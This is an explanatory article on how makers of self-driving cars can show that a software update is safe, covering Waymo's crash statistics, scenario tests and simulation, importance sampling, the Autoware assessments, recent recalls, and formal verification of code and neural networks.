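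The follow-up *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. In its example, an assessor who is 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse can count 1,000 clean winter scenarios as about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence adds less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work, and confidence that a change did no harm may well be harder to justify for an update.

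The belief that a new version is "no worse" also has to be about the specific failure being checked. Waymo's August 2025 release may have been safer overall than its predecessor, in which case a high value of c would have been correct for crashes, but the same value would have been wrong for failures around school buses.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The largest published record for driverless cars, Waymo's, combines data from all its software releases. The version published in September 2026 covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through the end of June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

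Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. For the human benchmark, it uses police crash records and traffic volumes from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human injury figure to account for them. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

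| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, saying even this distance is too short for a statistically significant comparison.

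Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark for injuries would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower. The advantage varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer in which one vehicle hit another from behind.

Teoh and colleagues independently checked an earlier period, though they relied on Waymo's mileage figures. They read the report of each crash from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, which excluded 78 per cent of the crashes they examined across all companies. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent below). The rate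 was only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 3 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven very few miles.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think the comparison mostly proves the value of automatic emergency braking, because it sets new cars with expensive sensors against the average human-driven car, which may be old and have a distracted driver. In response, Waymo cites a study it carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, in which its cars led to 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The large reduction at intersections also suggests that emergency braking isn't the whole explanation.

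Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Fewer people can be injured in a crash when the car is empty, so this probably exaggerates the reduction in injuries somewhat. It can't account for most of the reduction, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which an airbag inflated fell by the same 82 per cent.

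Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer crashes than humans doesn't make a car "safe", because the human figure includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Infobae also reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks such dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. The school bus fault, for example, caused no known collisions, so it doesn't show up in Waymo's comparison.

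### One record, many releases

These figures cannot show whether a particular release is safe. If one version had driven 14 million of the 271 million miles with twice the usual rate of injury crashes, it would have added about 9 crashes to a total of roughly 183, and the overall reduction would have fallen from 82 to 81 per cent. Waymo acknowledges this limitation, saying that splitting the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics and that it judges each new release by a separate approval process.

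The pooled record is better evidence about that process. Every release in it had passed Waymo's approval, and together they had an injury crash rate of 18 per cent of the human benchmark. If that figure is exact, releases with rates at or above the benchmark can't account for more than 18 per cent of the miles, because otherwise their crashes alone would have pushed the average higher. So versions that crashed as much as human drivers do have not often stayed on the road for long. Someone with no other information about the next release would have good reason to expect its rate to be well below the benchmark too.

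That expectation depends on the process staying much the same. Waymo has been replacing many small models with fewer, larger ones, and its approval methods have to change too. The average also gives more weight to good releases, since a maker that discovers a dangerous fault withdraws the version before it can drive many miles. Bad releases may therefore be more common than their share of the miles suggests.

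The record also doesn't show how the cars perform on kinds of road it leaves out, such as freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. In May 2026 it paused its freeway service because of trouble with construction zones, a problem that the 271 million miles on city streets had not revealed.

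## Scenario tests and simulation

Rare situations can take a long time to come up in ordinary driving, and each first encounter happens on a public road. Engineers therefore also create situations on purpose. They describe each one as a scenario that specifies the road, road users and conditions, and collect the scenarios into a test suite for release candidates. In simulation, they can run a candidate through thousands of scenarios, including some the fleet has never encountered, before anyone installs it on a car.

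When a candidate update passes the suite, the maker wants to conclude that it will also drive properly on the road. This follows only if the suite covers the situations that matter, the simulator matches the real world closely enough to give the right result, and engineers haven't tuned the software to the suite's scenarios. Someone also has to judge correctly whether the software passed each scenario, which is as hard as judging any other driving.

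### Replay, shadow mode, simulation and test tracks

In log replay, engineers run the new software on a recording of an earlier drive to see what it would have done. The recording includes the noise of real sensors, but the other vehicles in it can't react to the new software. Suppose a car running the old release slowed down and a van merged in front of it. If the new version would have kept its speed, there would have been no gap, and the van's driver would probably have waited. The recorded van moves over anyway, so the two vehicles overlap in the replay. If engineers count this as a collision, they may be blaming the new version for a crash that would never have happened, but if they ignore it, they may miss a real one.

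Shadow mode has the same weakness on a live road. It gives engineers fresh situations, but the new version isn't in control, so its choices don't affect where the car goes. Suppose it would steer 2 centimetres further left than the old version every tenth of a second. Each comparison shows a difference of 2 centimetres, which looks harmless. If the new version were in control and didn't correct the drift, the car would be a metre out of place after five seconds. The retraining study *ContinualDrive* similarly found that some planners matched human paths better than the original but drove worse in simulation.

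Replay and shadow mode are still good at finding the first moment when two versions disagree, and sometimes that's enough. If the old release waited beside a stopped school bus and the new one would have driven off, engineers don't need to know what would have happened next, because driving off is already illegal.

In closed-loop simulation, the new version controls a simulated car. The simulator calculates where the car ends up, what its sensors would detect there and how other road users would respond, then feeds this back to the software many times a second, so mistakes can build up as they would on the road. But everything after the starting point comes from models of sensors, vehicles and people, any of which may be wrong. Track tests use a real car, but they are slow, and mannequins have to replace pedestrians.

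### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tested its software before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests cover conflicts in which someone else, such as a driver running a red light, forces the Waymo to brake or swerve urgently.

Waymo's engineers began by combining types of road user, starting and finishing positions, traffic controls and manoeuvres, and removed combinations that lay outside the operational design domain (ODD) or couldn't lead to a conflict. They checked the remaining combinations against police crash records, recordings of human crashes and near misses, and their own test drives. They also looked for differences between the new cities and Chandler, the Phoenix suburb where Waymo already ran a service. Crowds of more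 than 20 pedestrians were 50 times more likely in San Francisco than in Chandler, for example, so the engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the car's path.

Kusano and colleagues estimated that including every possible appearance of every object could make the suite hundreds or thousands of times larger. The engineers couldn't test every variation, so they chose representative cases. When a car pulls out of a driveway, for instance, it makes little difference whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five. The suite's coverage therefore depends on engineers correctly judging which differences don't matter.

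To pass, the software has to do at least as well as a model of a sober driver whose eyes are already on the danger. Nobody drives like that all the time, since everyone looks away now and then. The model's response time is

a + b × t

where t is the time the surprising event takes to unfold, and a and b come from data on human drivers. A lower a makes the benchmark stricter, and Waymo used a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. The evaluation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and gives the model driver whichever result is best, an advantage no real driver has. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model prevented 84 per cent of the serious injury risk when it took the place of the driver who had to respond.

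Waymo tested the new software on more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. It compared collisions and likely serious injuries with those of the previous release, group by group, and the new software met the acceptance criterion on both. An update can pass this comparison even if it fails some scenarios that the previous release handled. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, the new software had more collisions because it braked hard where the previous release had braked lightly and passed close by. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it.

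Waymo also compared the suite with what happened on the road. Test drivers had often taken over from the software, and engineers simulated what would have happened if they hadn't. They reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which another road user had started the conflict. The suite didn't cover 106 of them (25 per cent), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added scenarios to fill the gaps.

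Kusano and colleagues took this as evidence that the suite already covered most such conflicts. But the other 313 collisions happened in simulation even though the suite covered those kinds of conflict. Some may have been unavoidable, and some may have involved earlier versions of the software. Even so, including a kind of conflict in the suite doesn't guarantee that the software can handle every example of it.

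This suite tests responses to other road users' sudden moves, so it was not meant to cover flooded roads, stopped school buses or construction zones. For those, Waymo uses other methods, including hazard analysis and "simulated deployments", which run new software through large amounts of recorded driving. Passing the suite's 13,000 scenarios is good evidence that the software can handle emergencies caused by other road users, but it is little evidence about the faults behind most of Waymo's later recalls.

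### Making rare events common

Kusano and colleagues did not weight their scenarios by how often they occur, so the results can't be turned into a crash rate. Simulating ordinary traffic would give a rate, but nearly all the computing time would go to uneventful driving. Importance sampling solves this by making dangerous events more common in the simulation and then giving each one less weight when calculating the rate.

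Let p(x) be the probability of a particular course of events x in ordinary traffic, and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic. Each run gets a weight:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

After n runs, the estimated crash rate per run is

(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) c(xᵢ)

where c is 1 if the run ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't.

If a certain crash happens once in a million ordinary runs, engineers will almost certainly see none in 10,000 runs. If they alter the simulated traffic so that the crash happens once in a hundred runs, 10,000 runs will produce about 100 crashes. To correct for the altered traffic, they give each crash a weight of 0.000001 / 0.01, or 1/10,000. The weighted crashes add up to 0.01, and dividing by the 10,000 runs gives the correct rate of one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million runs to produce as many crashes.

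This works well only if engineers make the right events more common. Suppose the software has a second kind of crash, just as rare, that nobody thought of. It has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 runs. If it doesn't appear, the estimate is half the true total. If it does, it counts with a weight of about 1, and the estimate is around 50 times too high. The method is unbiased because these errors cancel out over many repetitions of the whole test, but a maker that does the 10,000 runs only once will usually get a figure that is too low.

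Feng, Sun and colleagues made the idea practical for whole drives in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023). They used only the critical moments of the training data to train the simulated vehicles around the test car to make dangerous moves. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Several of them have since built a test that outsiders could apply to any self-driving car without knowing how its software works.

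*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides behavioral safety assessment into two tests. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test and uses known situations at different levels of difficulty. The Driving Intelligence Test puts the car in continuous simulated traffic and estimates its crash rate by importance sampling.

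At each moment in the traffic test, the program picks out the vehicle that poses the greatest danger. For every move that vehicle might make, it multiplies the move's probability by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash. It then makes the vehicle's dangerous moves more frequent and doesn't change how the other vehicles behave. Liu and colleagues estimate the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver in place of the software they are testing. The simulated traffic is therefore best at producing situations that would be dangerous for a human. If a new release has a weakness that people don't share, the simulation may not make it appear more often.

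### What the tests found in Autoware

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied both parts of the assessment to Autoware, an open-source Level 4 driving system. The competency test covered 14 skills. To test how Autoware responds when another vehicle cuts in, for example, they took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and graded them by how hard the car would have to brake. They left out trivial and unavoidable cases and chose more test cases from the difficult ones.

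Autoware drove each case three times and failed a skill if it collided even once. It passed 6 of the 14 skills. It had no collisions with pedestrians on crosswalks, but it crashed in 79 per cent of runs when a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. A test suite with pedestrians only on crosswalks would have missed those crashes. Three runs can also miss infrequent failures, since software that crashes in a given case 10 per cent of the time will get through all three runs 73 per cent of the time.

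The traffic test consisted of about 3,500 simulated laps of a route with junctions and roundabouts. Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. The result shows that the method can detect software that crashes very often. Telling two good releases apart would take far more runs, because both would crash much less often.

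The laps also exposed faults that a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes froze when another vehicle entered, but only if that vehicle was in a particular position relative to the car. Its developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. At a junction, Autoware stopped partway through a left turn to let another car pass, although that car had a red light. Autoware's prediction software didn't take traffic lights into account.

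Liu and colleagues tested two of the skills on a test track, using a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving. The car passed all ten cases. By the same reasoning as for clean miles, ten passes are consistent with a failure in about one in four such cases. Tesla had also reached version 14 by the time the results came out.

### How closely simulation matches the road

In the Michigan researchers' simulated traffic, human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The researchers produce these crashes by giving each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while, then adjusting the chances until the simulated crashes match the real ones. The match therefore shows that the adjustment worked, but it is weaker evidence that the simulated drivers would respond realistically to a driverless car that does something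 unusual.

Liu and colleagues also skipped Autoware's perception software and gave the rest of the system the true position of every object. They did the same in their track tests of Autoware, in which a real car drove among virtual vehicles. The tests could therefore reveal bad decisions but not a failure to detect a pedestrian. Autoware's crash rate with real sensors might be even higher.

Waymo's collision avoidance tests include perception, because noise in the sensor readings can determine how an emergency turns out. Most scenarios used sensor data that Waymo had recorded on a test track. To check the simulator, Waymo repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. The simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, and the simulated car had to be level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. A car that is further ahead has slowed less, so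 a simulator that meets these conditions tends to make the software look slightly worse than it is.

Erring in this direction is sensible, but the check is fairly loose. If the real car hit the target in three scenarios and the simulated car hit it in five others, the simulator would still meet the condition on collisions. The repeated scenarios also used only targets that a car can hit without hurting anyone, such as mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists. They did not directly check simulated conflicts with other vehicles, which made up 52 per cent of the suite.

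Newer simulators learn to generate sensor data. Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model in February, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. In one demonstration, the simulation begins with a real event, then switches to generated camera and lidar images as the Waymo car avoids a wrong-way driver. The simulator can produce new sensor data when the updated software drives differently from the recording, which addresses the main weakness of log replay. Waymo told Transport Topics that older simulators "are constrained by the on-road data they collect", while the new one can simulate situations its fleet never observed.

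Waymo calls the simulations from its World Model "hyper-realistic", but images that look real to a person can still differ from real ones in ways that affect a neural network. A better test of realism would be whether the same software drives the same way in a real scene and a generated version of it. There seem to be no published results of such a test for the World Model. The test would also be hardest to run for rare events such as tornadoes, where the simulator is most useful, because engineers have few or no real drives to compare with.

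### Tuning the software to the tests

Kusano and colleagues wanted a fixed suite so that Waymo could compare one release with the next. They noted that engineers could also use it to test individual changes during development. This helps engineers find mistakes early, but they also see the results many times while they are still changing the software.

Suppose a team builds 20 versions of the software, each of which would fail 5 per cent of all relevant situations, though not the same ones. On a suite of 1,000 scenarios, the average version fails 50, but by luck alone the best of the 20 will typically fail only about 37. If the team picks that version, its failure rate will appear to be 3.7 per cent, but it will fail about 5 per cent of new scenarios. The gap is larger if engineers also repair each failure in a way that works only for that scenario.

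A maker can guard against software that is tuned to its tests by trying the final candidate on scenarios that the developers have never seen. These are an independent check only until the developers examine the failures and start fixing them, so the maker needs a steady supply of new scenarios. Liu and colleagues vary the traffic at random on every lap, which makes it harder to tune software to their test. But two releases then face different traffic, so engineers need more runs to compare them fairly.

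### Two Waymos and one towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a truck in Phoenix was towing a pickup backwards, at an angle across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane, when a Waymo hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). The pickup's angle didn't match its direction of travel, and both cars predicted its movement wrongly. Waymo installed a fix across its fleet between 20 December and 12 January. This was Waymo's first recall and covered about 444 vehicles, according to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck*.

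Once one car has hit the pickup, another running the same software will probably hit it too if it meets the truck in much the same position. Two human drivers would be very unlikely to make the same rare mistake minutes apart, because their errors are largely independent. The whole fleet had the same weakness, and how much harm it caused depended on how many cars happened to meet such a truck.

This also makes a good scenario test unusually powerful, since one simulated run with a backwards pickup could have revealed the fault in every car. But a tester had to think of that scenario, and might well have included towed vehicles without turning one round. Waymo's suite relied partly on the assumption that different versions of the same object would lead to the same result, and Waymo tested separately whether its perception software could recognise them. Recognising the pickup wasn't enough,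 because its unusual angle misled the prediction software.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Claims Journal (2026) reported that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

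In February, about nine weeks before the car entered the water, Remix Reality's *Waymo Builds a World Model to Simulate the "Impossible" on the Road* (2026) listed floods among the things Waymo's simulator could generate. Waymo did not say in the recall report whether it had tested the software in simulated floods. To catch the fault, such tests would have needed deep water on a higher-speed road, since Waymo described the fault as specific to those roads. They would also have needed to check more than whether the car slowed down for water, because the car that ended up in the creek had slowed down.

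A test suite also has to include water that the car should drive through. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that in early May a Waymo blocked traffic in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through easily. If every simulated flood is deep, software that stops for any puddle will get a perfect score. Passable and impassable water may look almost identical to the car's sensors, because the surface largely hides the depth and current.

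Waymo immediately used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooded high-speed roads. Narrowing the ODD like this reduces how many situations the software has to handle, but it works only if Waymo can predict where the water will be. On 20 May, heavy rain flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood alert, and several Waymo cars drove into the water.

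*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that one passenger's car got stuck three times. The passenger, a videographer for the newspaper, said the car entered a flooded road at normal speed the second time. The San Antonio car had slowed because it detected the water, so the Atlanta car may have failed differently, by not detecting the water or not recognising it as dangerous. Tests of only what the car does after detecting a flood would have missed that failure. Waymo said afterwards that it would improve its cars' ability to detect and avoid flash floods. It didn't answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather alert would predict.

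### What a growing suite leaves out

Makers can reasonably reply that a test suite grows with every incident. Once engineers have added a scenario with a backward-facing pickup truck, they can test every later release against it.

How quickly adding situations from the road to the test suite makes the fleet safer depends on how many kinds of rare situation exist. Suppose there are 1,000, each of which occurs on average once in 100 million miles, and engineers permanently fix each one after its first appearance. After 100 million miles, about 368 will not yet have appeared. Together they still occur about once every 270,000 miles, or around 15 times a week for a fleet driving four million miles a week. After another 100 million miles, about 135 remain, and the rate falls to around five a week. The suite keeps improving, but more and more slowly, and the cars still encounter every new situation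 first on a public road. Expanding to new cities or to freeways also adds new kinds of situation.

Engineers also have to decide how broadly to interpret each incident. After the San Antonio flood, they could add tests for one flooded road, a hundred floods of different depths, or every case in which the road surface might not support a car. Narrow tests miss similar failures, but broad ones require engineers to imagine situations that haven't happened. Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in 2025 after minor crashes with obstacles in the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. In July 2026, the company filed a recall with NHTSA over freeway construction zones. In November, it filed another because its cars might enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering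 its robotaxis*. Closed lanes are so similar to construction zones that broader tests in the summer might have included them.

A test suite that grows from incidents covers situations that earlier versions handled badly. If every earlier release handled a situation well, engineers may never have written a test for it, so the suite might not catch a new release that fails there.

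## Mathematical proof and checks made while driving

Even a large test suite contains a limited number of scenarios. In formal verification, engineers write a program and a requirement as exact mathematical statements, then prove that the program meets the requirement for every input the statements allow.

Suppose one small part of a planner caps the car's speed. If the requested speed is at or below the legal limit, the program outputs the request, and otherwise it outputs the limit. A number in a modern computer can typically take 2⁶⁴ values, so testing every possible request against a single limit would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second. A proof that the output never exceeds the limit only has to cover two cases. In the first, the output is the request, which is no higher than the limit, and in the second, it is the limit itself. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles,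 2026) describes this as the difference between "exists" and "forall", since a test shows what happens for some input while a proof covers every input.

Such a proof shows that the car is safe only if the theorem states the right property, the mathematical model matches the car and the world, and the proof's assumptions hold on the road. A proof about the speed cap could fall short on all three conditions. The legal limit may be too fast in fog, so staying under it would not make the car safe. The model leaves out steep hills, where the car may go faster than the speed the program outputs. The proof also assumes that the program receives the correct limit, so it would still be valid if the map listed 45 mph for a street signed for 35 and the car drove at 45.

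### Rice's theorem

No tool can correctly determine, for every possible driving program, whether it would ever pass a stopped school bus. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under the theorem, the same limit holds for any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack.

Suppose the bus tool existed. Take any program P, disconnect it from the car's controls, and add an instruction at the end that drives the car past a stopped bus. The combined program passes the bus only if P eventually finishes. The tool would reveal whether P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

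Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, so a practical tool has to be able to return "don't know". Engineers can make that result rarer by writing simpler code. The theorem still allows proofs about individual programs, even complicated ones. The proof for the speed cap took two steps. Strictly, the theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. A car's computer has a fixed amount, so a tool could in principle check every state it can be in, but a single gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion states.

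### What engineers can prove about ordinary code

The best-known proof about a working program covers seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs from interfering with each other). Proving that its 8,700 lines of code meet their specification took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). No maker of self-driving cars could put that much work into a release that it will replace in a few weeks.

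Mathematical proof of software has since come to take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how researchers from the AI company and from Theorem, a software verification firm, used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned the expected result of each test into a theorem that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq, a program that checks proofs step by step, confirmed them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details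 Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that a typical proof was about 600,000 lines long and that nobody had to read it. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) had explained that this is acceptable because the proof checker rejects any nonsense a language model writes and is small enough for people to examine thoroughly. The work also exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of almost 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

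After Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and then proved the repaired version, which is the most useful result for a maker that keeps changing its software. If engineers can repeat a proof in days, they can make it a condition of every build, much like a regression test. They would have to repeat it often, because these proofs cover the compiled instructions, which change even when the same code is compiled with different settings. Keles notes that proving the compiled instructions removes the need to trust the compiler, and compilers have many bugs. Manual work is poorly suited to this pace. According to Inc. Russia, Apple formally verified a cryptographic library but has to be conservative about updating it because the audits take so long.

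The theorems are still narrow. They cover programs that do one thing at a time, on a modelled version of Linux and one type of processor, while a car's software runs many tasks at once. For some programs, Anthropic published specifications but could not prove that the programs meet them. A planner that drove past every stopped school bus could also satisfy a theorem of this kind, because the software itself would never crash.

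Proofs about ordinary code could be more useful for car software that doesn't have to interpret traffic, such as the software that installs updates. Anthropic's researchers found a flaw in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks software before running it. The flaw was in the update process and could have let the chip run unchecked software, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Caliptra is meant for data centres, but a car's secure boot does a similar job. Engineers can state exactly what that job requires, which is that the chip never runs software without a valid signature, so this property is a good candidate for proof.

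### Choosing what to prove

An experiment by the same researchers shows how much finding bugs can depend on knowing what to prove. They gave Claude old versions of four programs containing 21 known bugs, each of which broke an invariant, a rule that the program should always obey. In one method, Claude tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct and looked for the point where the proof failed. It found 8 of the bugs when it had to work out the invariants from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied them. With ordinary code review, supplying the invariants raised the number from 11 to 20. Telling Claude which rule was broken is a big hint, and a maker that writes the wrong theorem would not have it.

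Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise think that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and the model. They work for a verification company that sells help with this writing, but the size of recent projects supports their view. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof, which a program checked. The result also depends on about 26,000 lines that describe the required properties and how the processor behaves, and no proof checker can establish whether those descriptions are right.

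Inc. Russia reports that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers may feel falsely secure if AI writes the specification as well. It also quotes Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, who said that his company had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more faults in the verified code. Wilson has a commercial interest in promoting testing, but tests very likely do find faults in verified code sometimes.

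The same could happen with driving software. Engineers might well have proved that Waymo's cars met the first formula for obeying a police officer's hand signal, and the car would still have driven into the junction once traffic hid the officer. Keles therefore wants people to name the property they verified instead of calling software "formally verified", which would be a good habit for car makers too.

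A wrong model can spoil a proof just as easily. A proof about Tesla's braking software that assumed a steady supply of video results would not have revealed the cause of the false braking in 2021, because that assumption would have ruled out the fault, which lay between two chips.

### Bounds for a neural network

A trained network is a long series of multiplications, additions and other simple steps, so engineers can prove facts about it even though nobody wrote its rules by hand. In the simplest method, interval bound propagation, they replace each input with a range and calculate a range for every later value.

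Take a tiny invented network that decides whether to brake. Its inputs are the gap to the vehicle ahead, g, in tens of metres, and the closing speed, s, in metres per second. It computes two hidden values and an output:

h₁ = max(0, s − g)

h₂ = max(0, s + g − 4)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

The car brakes if y is above zero. The engineers want to prove that it brakes whenever the gap is 10 to 20 metres and the closing speed is 4 to 5 m/s, so g runs from 1 to 2 and s from 4 to 5.

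| Value | Smallest possible | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 4 − 2 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| h₂ | 4 + 1 − 4 = 1 | 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 |
| y | 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 | 2 × 4 − 1 = 7 |

Since y is at least 1, the car brakes in all these situations, including the infinitely many that nobody could test. The bounds are a little too wide because the smallest h₁ needs a closing speed of 4 and the largest h₂ needs a closing speed of 5, and the car can't have both closing speeds at once. The true range of y is 2 to 6.

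Suppose retraining changes the 2 in the last formula to 1.4. The lower bound becomes 1.4 × 2 − 3 = −0.2, and the proof fails. The car may still brake every time, but this calculation doesn't prove it. The engineers can split the range of closing speeds in two and calculate a bound for each half. For closing speeds from 4 to 4.5, h₁ is at least 2 and h₂ at most 2.5, so y is at least 0.3. For 4.5 to 5, h₁ is at least 2.5 and h₂ at most 3, so y is at least 0.5. Both bounds are positive, which proves that the updated network still brakes across the whole range.

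Modern tools use tighter bounds and split automatically, but each split can double the work. For networks built from steps like these, the exact problem is NP-complete, and every known method for solving it can take time that grows exponentially with the number of hidden values. The tools can still handle far more than two hidden values. By 2022, the test problems in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, or adjustable values. Each problem was to determine whether slight changes to one photograph, affecting anywhere from one pixel to the whole image, could alter the network's answer.

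### Why nobody can prove that a network recognises school buses

A proof about one photograph is much weaker than what a driver needs. For a photograph of a school bus that the network labels correctly, the proof might establish that slightly brightening or darkening the pixels won't change the label. But it doesn't cover the bus moving a little to one side, because that turns pixels along the edges of the bus from yellow to grey or from grey to yellow, which is far more than a slight change. The proof also can't establish that the original label was right, so a person has to judge that.

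The maker would like to prove that the network reports a school bus whenever the camera image contains one. To do so, engineers would have to define which images contain a school bus. The definition would have to include buses that are dirty, half hidden behind a lorry or lit only by headlights, and exclude a bus on a billboard or reflected in a shop window. For the braking network, "a gap of 10 to 20 metres" defined the inputs completely, but nobody has a similar definition of a school bus in terms of pixels. If engineers had one, they could program it into the car instead of training a network to recognise buses.

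One way around this is to define the images through a simulator. This makes the theorem exact, because it covers every image the simulator can draw of its model bus within set ranges of distance, angle and lighting. But the maker then needs evidence that the network responds to real buses as it does to simulated ones, and that evidence can only come from tests with real images.

### Carrying a proof over to the next version

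When an update changes one part of a release, contracts between the parts can let engineers keep their proofs about the rest. The programming researcher Bertrand Meyer introduced the method in the 1980s. Each part's contract lists preconditions, which the part may assume about its inputs, and postconditions, which it must guarantee about its outputs if those assumptions hold. The other proofs still hold after an update if the new version of the part assumes no more and guarantees no less than the old one.

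In *Lifecycle Management of Automotive Safety-Critical Over the Air Updates* (2022), Guissouma, Hohl and colleagues describe an update process built around contracts. The process is meant to show that an update is compatible and safe for every variant of the car that receives it. They tried it on three updates to an adaptive cruise control, using a mock-up of a car's electronics.

A contract could have prevented the imagined accident in which engineers corrected a perception error of 20 centimetres and the planner began passing cyclists too closely. Suppose the contract allows perception to be wrong by up to 20 centimetres in either direction and requires the planner to always leave 1.5 metres. The original planner passed cyclists at a reported distance of 1.3 metres, so the true distance could have been as little as 1.1 metres, and its proof would have failed at the start. A planner that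 keeps a reported distance of 1.7 metres would meet the contract and remain safe whether or not anyone corrected perception.

But a contract covers only the promises that someone thought to write. Waymo's new prediction method may have been at least as accurate as the old one, in which case it would have met a contract about accuracy. To catch the school bus fault, engineers would have needed a promise about the predictions made beside a stopped bus, or a proof that the car stays stopped whatever the predictions are. For perception, engineers can write a requirement to locate every cyclist to within 20 centimetres, but they can't define a cyclist in pixels, so they can only measure how often the software succeeds.

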